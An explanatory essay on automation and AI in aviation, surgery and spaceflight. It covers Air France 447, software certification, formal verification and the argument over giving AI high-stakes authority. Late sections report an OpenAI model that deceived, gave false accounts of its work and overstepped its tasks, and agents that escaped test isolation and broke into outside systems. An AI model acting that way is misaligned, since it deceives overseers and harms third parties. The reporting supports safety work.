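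Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any ability. A doctor used to seeing growths marked on the screen might search less carefully without the marks, but might soon readjust. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. An editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, was more reassuring, as its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, suggests. The Polish result doesn't establish that AI generally makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well they work without it.

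### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving the two co-pilots in the cockpit.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, a control mode without stall protection. The table shows what followed, according to the flight recorders.

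| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right took the controls and soon pulled the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display showed the correct speed again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning began and continued for 54 seconds; the flying pilot selected full power and kept pulling the nose up |
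| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled, meaning its wings could no longer hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but no one in the cockpit said that they were stalling. The original fault had not required a dramatic response. In BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds or so, the aircraft slowly rolled left if the pilot did nothing, but its height barely changed.

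BEA found several reasons why the crew may not have recognised the stall:

- The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message told the pilots so. One message gave a maximum speed, which may have made them think they were flying too fast.
- An alarm for leaving the chosen height sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. BEA cites experiments suggesting that people with a heavy visual workload can fail to take in an alarm.
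- The flight director, a set of bars on the display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back. At times it called for the nose to go up.
- The aircraft shook as it stalled. The co-pilots' training had linked shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

The stall warning also stopped when the stall was at its worst. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and they could not give the warning without those readings. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

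Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Control passed to the pilots suddenly, and neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. But they had been discussing the weather, had changed course two minutes before the speed readings were lost, and noticed the loss within seconds, so fading attention doesn't explain the crash. They had trouble working out what the loss meant and keeping the aircraft steady in the meantime.

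The safety analysis classed a complete loss of speed readings as "major" on the assumption that, as with MCAS, the crew would diagnose the fault quickly. BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out this assumption.

### Crews that kept control

Accident statistics include Air France 447 but leave out flights whose crews coped with the same fault. BEA studied 13 of these flights, all on A330s or similar A340s. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, and a stall warning sounded on nine. The crews generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original height, apart from five deliberate descents.

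None of the crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and four did not identify the problem correctly. They mostly held the nose steady or descended a little, and the readings came back. These cases are good evidence for having pilots on board, but they also show that the designers were wrong about how pilots would respond.

A crew from the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in 2003. After their speed sensors iced over, both pilots raised the nose, one of them by pulling the stick all the way back. But they pushed the nose down firmly when the stall warning sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

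Pilots have rescued aircraft from other automation faults, including the Lion Air crew who switched off the trim motor on the flight before the first 737 MAX crash. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such examples. BEA chose its 13 flights because it had enough data on them, and it knew of others. Airlines would also need to count uneventful cases, as hospitals would for surgical devices, and cases where pilots created the problem themselves.

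### One pilot or two?

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that one can rest while two stay in the cockpit, which is why Air France 447 had three. Aircraft makers and regulators have considered using fewer pilots. In **extended minimum crew operations**, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In **single-pilot operations**, the flight would have only one pilot.

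The industry argues that better technology could make flying safer and more efficient. EASA cites these possible gains, along with the industry's needs, as reasons for studying smaller crews. The cruise is usually quiet and the autopilot does most of the flying, so two pilots might be enough for a flight that now needs three. This would save airlines money, and better automation might prevent some errors that a second pilot would miss.

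Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, strongly oppose single-pilot airline flights. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports the pilots' view that airlines should not compromise safety "for commercial convenience". The unions also have jobs to protect, so both sides have a financial interest.

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which included *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). According to AIN (2025), the study concluded that equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Those who want to remove a pilot therefore still have to show that flights would be as safe, but the study didn't establish that a smaller crew would be more dangerous.

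EASA had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it paused work on new rules. It first wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). AFM (2025) called the pause temporary and expected Airbus to continue its research.

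Air France 447 gives some support to each side of the debate over leaving one pilot in the cockpit while another rests. The second co-pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to descend. A lone pilot would have had to notice the climb without help. The captain took almost a minute to return after the first call, and by then the aircraft was falling. Such a delay is a serious problem for any plan that relies on waking a resting pilot. But having two pilots in the cockpit did not prevent the crash, and a clear message about the speed readings might have helped more than a third pilot.

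### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a **moral crumple zone**. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

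Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error for the crash of Flight 447. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that a French court acquitted both companies of manslaughter in 2023 but recognised their civil liability. The court accepted that the companies had made mistakes, but not that these had been proven to cause the crash.

An appeals court reversed the verdict on 21 May 2026, called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, criticised the lower court for ignoring the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions.

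Air France was accused of failing to train its crews to handle iced-over speed sensors, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about them. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that the news agency's own investigation found Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002. Both companies said they would appeal.

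The ruling rejects the idea that the pilots were to blame, but "solely" seems to go too far the other way. BEA, which does not assign blame, listed the pilots' control movements among the causes. It also asked whether another crew in the same position would have done the same. The answer was largely yes for the surprise and the unused procedure, but less clear for the long pull on the stick. BEA could explain the first pull fairly easily but not why the pilot kept pulling, and the 13 other crews had kept their aircraft under control.

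Countries divide liability for surgical injuries differently, but a patient can generally sue the surgeon or hospital for careless treatment and the manufacturer for a defective product. If a surgeon steering a da Vinci robot mistakes one duct for another, the surgeon is the more likely defendant. If an instrument moves without a command, the manufacturer or whoever maintains the robot would be suspected. Fault is harder to assign with a bone-milling robot, because a misplaced cut could come from the software's plan, the surgeon's approval of it, the team's measurement of the bone or the machine itself.

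A surgical robot that learned from data would make it harder to decide how much responsibility the surgeon bears. Suppose it starts to cut the wrong duct and finishes in one second, but the surgeon needs two seconds to stop it. Blaming the surgeon for failing to intervene would make them a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had no time to prevent. The surgeon would bear more responsibility if the robot had shown which duct it was going to cut and waited for approval, and the picture was clear enough to tell the ducts apart.

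## Approving learned software for safety-critical use

A supervisor may have no time to stop a mistake, so regulators want evidence about safety-critical software before anyone relies on it. For airliners, developers produce most of that evidence by following DO-178C, a standard the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. The standard assumes that people designed the program's behaviour, so it is hard to apply to learned software.

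### How conventional flight software gets approved

DO-178C has five software levels, based on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft and break them down into requirements for each system, each program and each small piece of code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it. They must also trace all code back to a requirement, which exposes code that nobody asked for. Testers also test the software with failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data, as Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

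Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Spoilers are panels on the wings that help keep an aircraft on the runway after landing. A program might, for example, extend them if the pilot has armed them (A) and the wheels are either carrying weight (B) or spinning (C). This rule, "A and (B or C)", has eight possible combinations of conditions, but four tests are enough.

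| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A can affect the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If the programmer forgot about the spinning wheels and wrote "A and B", the program would still pass tests 1 and 2, which are enough for level B, but it would fail test 4.

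A decision with 20 separate conditions needs at least 21 tests of this kind, whereas trying every combination would take more than a million. Like other tests based on a specification, these can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

### Where the method breaks down for a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Engineers can trace and test this program in the usual way, but the network's behaviour comes from the weights, which a training procedure sets.

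The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes a broken link between a learned system's requirements and its weights. The designer can write requirements for the system but can't derive lower-level ones that explain the weights, so nobody can say which requirement any one of the thousands of weights meets.

Measuring test coverage also stops being useful, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

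Engineers also normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It considers this the largest challenge, because a designer has to show that the network does its job and does nothing harmful.

### Evidence that could replace tracing

EASA's approach, **learning assurance**, shifts much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. Engineers first state the operating conditions. For a camera that finds runways, these might include daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres and an approach slope of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. The data must represent those conditions. If ten factors matter and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Engineers can't photograph every combination, so they have to justify which ones they leave out.

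The data must also be accurate, and the test pictures must be separate from the training pictures. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, the test can't reliably confirm an error rate of 0.1 per cent. EASA wants developers to record the whole process from raw data to finished network, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its source, such as a batch of mislabelled pictures.

EASA also asks for a **generalisation bound**, a limit on how badly the network could do on new data. In one simple bound, a network tested on *n* independent pictures has, with 95 per cent confidence, a true error rate no higher than the measured rate plus √(3/(2*n*)). For 10,000 pictures, this margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 1.5 million pictures. Other formulas give tighter limits when errors are rare, but even with those, a test of practical size is too small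 to prove that a network meets aviation's billion-hour target.

The bound holds only if the test pictures are independent and resemble those the camera will take in service. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 50 landings may provide little more evidence than 50 independent pictures. Even a low error rate per picture can be too high for an aircraft. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so one error in 10,000 pictures means an average of 3.6 errors an hour. The rest of the system has to catch these errors, for instance by comparing each picture with the ones before it.

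Monitoring software in service can reveal changes that the original data didn't cover, such as a new type of runway lighting. The FAA distinguishes "learned" software, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" software, which keeps changing in use. A manufacturer can retrain a fixed network on data from flights, but has to show that each new version is safe. The FAA expected software that learns in service to remain a research topic for more than three years.

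Designers can also rely on a runtime monitor with a backup system, but if the backup can guarantee safety, the FAA wants them to explain why it isn't the main system. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as when the backup always climbs away from the runway, which may be very safe but doesn't land the aircraft.

### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Tests check a limited number of inputs, while **formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly for every input in a stated range. Its best-known use on a neural network involved ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance program.

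ACAS Xu compares five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had stored calculated scores for these in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too big for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the memory needed to about 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, which described the other aircraft's position and heading and both aircraft's speeds. Each neuron passed on its result if it was positive and passed on zero otherwise.

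A network with two neurons shows how such a proof works. Suppose the input *x* lies between 0 and 1, the neurons calculate max(0, 2*x* − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2*x*), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so considering them separately proves only that the output is at most 2. But the first neuron gives zero when *x* is 0.5 or less, and the second does when *x* is 0.5 or more. At least one of them is therefore always zero, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim.

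Each of a network's 300 neurons can be either at zero or above zero, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) skipped nearly all of these patterns by splitting a problem into cases only where they had to. They tested ten properties, including a rule that a network must never rate "no turn needed" as the best advice when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They proved that 42 networks obey this rule. They also found inputs that violated some of the other properties, and a few checks ran out of time.

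The proofs cover infinitely many situations, which no amount of testing could do, but they left several dangers open:

- Ten properties don't add up to a full definition of safe collision avoidance.
- The proofs assume correct sensor readings, so they don't cover a drone that misjudges where the other aircraft is.
- They concern one piece of advice at a time, while avoiding a collision can take a series of turns. Later research combined the networks with models of how the aircraft move.
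- They treat the arithmetic as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

Applying the method to camera images is harder still. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives the software at least a million inputs, and nobody has a formula for "every picture that contains a runway". Engineers can instead try to prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the software's answer. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer was right, and it doesn't apply to other pictures.

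Verification programs have become much faster since 2017, and the ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for them. Certification has moved more slowly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify this technology with confidence.

The most concrete progress has come on a simpler job, suggesting cruising heights. Collins Aerospace trained a small network to do this in place of a slow calculation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins have agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The software is level D because it only advises the pilot. As with the ACAS Xu networks, engineers can compare the network's answers with those of a conventional method, which they can't do when a network has to recognise something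 in a picture.

### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

EASA wants general rules first, while the FAA agrees on evidence project by project and plans to generalise later. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to bring their approval processes for new technology closer together, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, covers software that assists people (Level 1) and software that acts under human oversight (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on Level 3, in which a person may be remote or absent. That guidance is at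 an earlier stage than the proposed rules.

The FAA's roadmap has no legal force. It advises companies to begin with less critical software, and in 2024 it estimated that methods for highly critical learned software might be possible in three to five years.

Both agencies are also helping to write a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, to cover the steps DO-178C can't. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. The first edition covers only networks trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged, and only up to level C. EASA has set the same limits for its first approvals.

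The table shows how these limits would affect some functions. It gives likely levels for landing and flight control, because the actual level depends on the aircraft and its backup systems.

| Function of the learned software | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cruising height | D | Allowed; the FAA has agreed on the evidence |
| Pointing out other aircraft to a pilot | C | Allowed if the evidence is good enough |
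| Landing by camera in thick fog | A | Too critical |
| Controlling an airliner's wing and tail surfaces | A | Too critical |
| Any task learned by reinforcement | Any | Left for a later edition |
| Any task on which the software keeps learning in flight | Any | Excluded |

The limit at level C works only if engineers rate the hazard correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which normally corresponds to level C, because it wrongly guessed how pilots would react. The first edition of the standard also leaves out human factors, such as pilots' reactions.

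### Clearing and updating surgical software

In the US, most surgical robots reach hospitals through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device has the same intended use as one already on the market and is as safe and effective. Any new technology in the device must not raise different questions of safety. A clinical trial is not always necessary.

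This route suits a new da Vinci model whose surgeon still controls every movement. A robot like SRT-H, which chooses its own movements, would probably raise new questions and so need one of the FDA's other routes, which include a full approval process for the riskiest devices.

Manufacturers often want to retrain learned software after it goes on sale, which creates a further problem. Since 2022, US law has let them agree on a **predetermined change control plan** with the FDA beforehand. The plan lists the permitted changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks the changes could create. For example, a company could use pictures from more hospitals to retrain a program that labels anatomy, as long as the program still met an agreed accuracy, but it could not use the plan to make the program perform surgical cuts.

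If a useless update has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test by luck and the company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Using new test pictures for each attempt wouldn't remove this risk, so the company also has to count its failed attempts. If each version is allowed to be 1 percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by 10 points, so the plan should compare every version with the original.

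In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body. They must also evaluate the clinical evidence, which may come from a similar device. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need such a certificate. Like the US plan, it allows changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment.

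These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law of July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI. Manufacturers must still follow the medical device rules in the meantime. The AI Act applies to aircraft differently, through EASA's own rules.

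### NASA as its own judge

NASA needs no outside certificate for the software that drives Perseverance. NASA owns the rover, nobody is on board, and the agency and its funders bear most of the loss if a drive goes wrong. The rover's nuclear generator did need separate safety approval before launch, because an accident could have affected people on Earth.

NASA's reviews can be strict, as the long test campaign for the rover's scheduling program showed. But its managers can weigh a risk against the science they expect to gain, so they could try routes drafted by Claude without first establishing how often the model makes mistakes. An airline can't make that trade-off on behalf of its passengers, and NASA applies separate safety rules to spacecraft that carry people.

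### Too strict for aircraft, too lenient for surgery?

Some developers complain that aviation's rules keep out systems that would make flying safer. One example is PilotEye, a learned system that spots other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. Its makers applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, and it was still under review when AIN (2025) described it. AOPA reported in October 2025 that no regulator had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. PilotEye does not appear to have been approved by December 2026.

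The regulators accept part of this complaint. The FAA's roadmap describes uncertainty about acceptable methods as a barrier to adoption, and EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI can improve safety in ways that conventional software can't. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA won't lower the level of a learned part just because it belongs to a larger system.

The case for faster approval is strongest for software like PilotEye, because if it misses an aircraft, the pilot can still look out of the window, though pilots might do so less once they trust the display. The case is much weaker for software used to land in fog, where the pilots may have no way to catch an error. It's also unclear how much of the five years was due to the regulators' demands and how much to the company's own work.

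In surgery, the complaint is the opposite. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route wasn't designed to establish that devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. One concern was that the FDA can clear a device because it is similar to an earlier one that was itself cleared by comparison. Most of the level 1 robots that Lee and colleagues studied had no clinical test data in their FDA files.

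Manufacturers can reasonably argue that a new grip on a familiar instrument doesn't need a trial, and that requiring one would delay improvements. That argument is less persuasive when new software changes what surgeons see or what the robot does, because the software can introduce errors that were not possible with the earlier device.

A trial before clearance would help, but it would probably be too small to measure how often the rarest injuries occur, so regulators would also need records of later operations.

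## Whether this record supports giving AI more high-stakes work

Regulators approve one system for one use at a time. People who want AI to do more dangerous work often argue more broadly, from the whole record of autopilots, surgical robots and rovers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Machines already hold life-and-death authority.
2. They have used it reliably.
3. Engineers know why they have been reliable.
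4. Newer AI systems share the causes of that reliability, or developers can add them.

The argument that AI can take on more high-stakes work is weakest in the step from older machines to newer AI systems, but its other premises also need qualifying.

### Narrow authority and a shared record

Some machines have life-and-death authority. The F-16's ground-collision system can take the controls from a pilot, and Garmin Autoland can choose an airport and land the plane there, but each has authority over only one narrow task. Most surgical robots cleared in the US have no authority, because the surgeon controls every movement.

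*How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion article in Aviation Week, separates automation, which aircraft have had for decades, from AI, which makes decisions, and describes AI as still far from guiding aircraft. Both claims have exceptions, because Autoland makes decisions by written rules, and learned software has flown test aircraft with safety pilots on board. But the article is right that AI is still far from guiding airliners, so their record is mostly evidence about software that engineers wrote line by line.

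Airlines have an excellent safety record, but crews and automation achieved it together. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Suppose the automation makes an error that would cause a crash once in 10,000 flights, and the crew fails to correct one in every 1,000 of those errors. One flight in 10 million would then crash, compared with one in 10,000 without crews. These figures are invented, and they leave out the crashes that pilots cause, which removing crews would prevent. Perseverance's record also depends on its human drivers, who mark sandy ground for it and corrected the waypoints that Claude drafted.

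### Why flying became safe

Aviation probably has its record because manufacturers state the conditions in which a system may operate, expand those conditions slowly, provide a fallback and share what they learn from accidents. The University of North Dakota article explains that anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts pool the reports and look for patterns that tend to come before accidents.

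Will Hunt's report *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) describes the slow expansion of AI in aviation. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt found that the industry was using AI for maintenance forecasts, route planning and advice, but not for full control of a flight. He also found little evidence that competition would outweigh safety concerns. A crash makes passengers nervous about every airline, so companies avoid competing on safety. Airbus once withdrew an advertisement that hinted its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, after many airlines objected.

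It's hard to prove that these habits produced the safety record, because nobody can rerun aviation's history without one of them. Failures provide some evidence that the habits matter. Ingenuity crashed after it flew over terrain unlike what its designers had assumed, and MCAS acted on one sensor without checking it against another. But Boeing built MCAS in an industry that had all four habits, so they don't guarantee safety.

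If Nancy Leveson is right that preventing accidents depends on managers, regulators and crews as well as software, a developer can't do it by improving the software alone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to the governance of AI.

### Aviation compared with general-purpose AI

People can ask the same general-purpose model to write a program, summarise a patient's notes or plan a rover's drive. The table compares an automatic landing system with such a model working as an **agent**, which can use tools and take many steps by itself.

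| | Automatic landing system | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Land on a suitable runway | Almost anything a user asks |
| Operating conditions | Stated limits on wind, visibility and equipment | No short list |
| New versions | Engineers re-test changes against written requirements | A new model can follow within weeks and behave differently |
| Fallback | The crew takes over or climbs away | Limits on access, and monitors that can pause the agent |
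| Who investigates failures | Usually an independent agency, if the accident is serious | Mostly the developer |

Without a list of operating conditions, it is unclear what a test result applies to. An engineer can test a landing system at its crosswind limit, but "almost anything" gives the engineer no specific limit to test. Hunt writes in Fortune (2020) that aircraft certification examines every possible input and output, whereas many AI models react differently to even slight changes in the input.

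People, like AI models, don't have a short list of operating conditions, and regulators still license pilots and surgeons after exams and supervised practice. The comparison has merit, but licensing works partly because human weaknesses are familiar and vary from person to person. A thousand copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, and the next version may lose a strength of the last one.

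### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found such a loss in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped plans to release the model in October because it had not met OpenAI's safety standards. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

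The model had also become better at finishing its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Perseverance's engineers faced a similar choice when cautious settings kept stopping the rover, and they raised its planning limit for tilt by several degrees. Developers can't keep a model within its permissions by adjusting a number, so they have to change its training and then test how it behaves.

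The episode is good evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily more reliable. It is less direct evidence about surgery or flight, because OpenAI meant the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The safety check worked, as testing revealed the problem before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision to pull the model as a normal part of business.

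Developers can also set limits outside the model. An agent with no connection to a drug pump can't change a patient's dose. But these limits can have gaps. The same month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a different agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. In July, its agents had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that isolation alone is not enough, and the company now combines it with monitoring and other protections. As with an airliner's spare computers, the extra protections help much less if the model can find one way past all of them.

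### The case for moving faster

Keeping AI out of high-stakes work can also lead to deaths, because people make fatal mistakes too. Where surgeons are scarce, a patient's alternative to a robot may be no operation. Suppose a disease kills 50 of every 1,000 untreated patients, while 2 die if a surgeon operates and 10 if a robot does. For every 1,000 patients, using the robot would lead to eight more deaths where a surgeon was available, but 40 fewer where none was.

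Distance can rule out a human operator. A surgeon on Earth couldn't steer instruments inside an astronaut on Mars, because a correction could arrive more than 40 minutes after bleeding started.

General models also improved rapidly during 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the September release as bringing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

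A general model might be safer than narrow automation in some emergencies. Airlines rely on pilots to deal with failures that no checklist covers, and a model trained on every manual and accident report might help. But to justify giving it control, developers would have to show how rarely it makes things worse. A surgical model might improve from completing half its operations to completing 95 per cent, but if every remaining failure injured a patient, it would still injure 50 in 1,000, about 17 times the typical rate at which surgeons damage the main bile duct in gallbladder operations.

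People also disagree about how good a machine has to be. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that making self-driving cars as safe as human drivers is too low a goal, because the cars would still kill about 36,500 people a year in the US. But human drivers already kill about that many, so cars that were 10 per cent safer would save about 3,650 lives a year. The column's higher standard makes sense as a long-term goal, but waiting for cars to meet it could lead to more deaths.

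Hunt suggested in Fortune that better rules could reduce the delay. Andy Taylor, an air traffic controller at Heathrow, wanted AI to flag when each aircraft had cleared the runway, so that controllers could attend to other things. His biggest obstacle was that aviation had no AI safety rules. Hunt warned that without such rules the benefits of AI could remain "always a few years away".

### The case for caution

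Hunt still wanted aviation to begin with less critical work, which would give engineers practice in checking AI before lives depended on it. Gupta writes that Hunt also urged regulators to develop standards together and encourage companies to share information about failures.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, takes a stricter view of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. She flew for the US Navy for nine years and saw accidents that involved miscommunication between pilots and computers, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). In *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a ban until engineers can model and predict its "hallucinations", or made-up outputs. She considers generative AI unsuitable wherever errors could kill people.

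In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a later analysis for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings calls for strict testing of AI weapons "rather than outright bans". This is a milder position on AI in general, but she still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. She also told a conference covered by AFCEA, a defence technology association, that companies should not put generative AI into any safety-critical system, especially if no government body can evaluate it.

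Her condition for lifting the ban may be stricter than necessary. Nobody can predict when a particular pilot will make a mistake, but airlines can measure how often pilots make them and add checks to catch them. Developers could do the same for a model in one narrow role, with a person or a simpler program checking its output. The record of aircraft, surgical robots and rovers supports giving AI more roles of that kind, but gives little support for putting a general-purpose model in charge of a whole flight or operation.

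### Safety cases

A developer can argue for one use at a time by writing a **safety case**, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For automatic landing in fog, it might have these parts:

1. **Claim:** the system can safely land this type of aircraft on approved runways with a visual range of at least 300 feet.
2. **Hazards:** these include a distorted guidance beam, a failed computer and a late flare.
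3. **Argument:** for each hazard, engineers explain how the design prevents it or how the crew can cope.
4. **Evidence:** they support each explanation with fault analyses, simulations, test landings and service reports.

A reviewer can then challenge one step, such as the assumption that pilots would notice a late flare in time.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British rules required one for offshore oil and gas installations from 1992, and by 2014 three-quarters of the country's military aircraft had one drawn in a standard diagram notation.

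*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should also have to explain why their systems are safe enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies. On 28 September 2026, as news of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation came out, OpenAI published its own guidelines. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

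The guidelines recommend checking training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and automatically pausing a run that becomes dangerous. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before public release.

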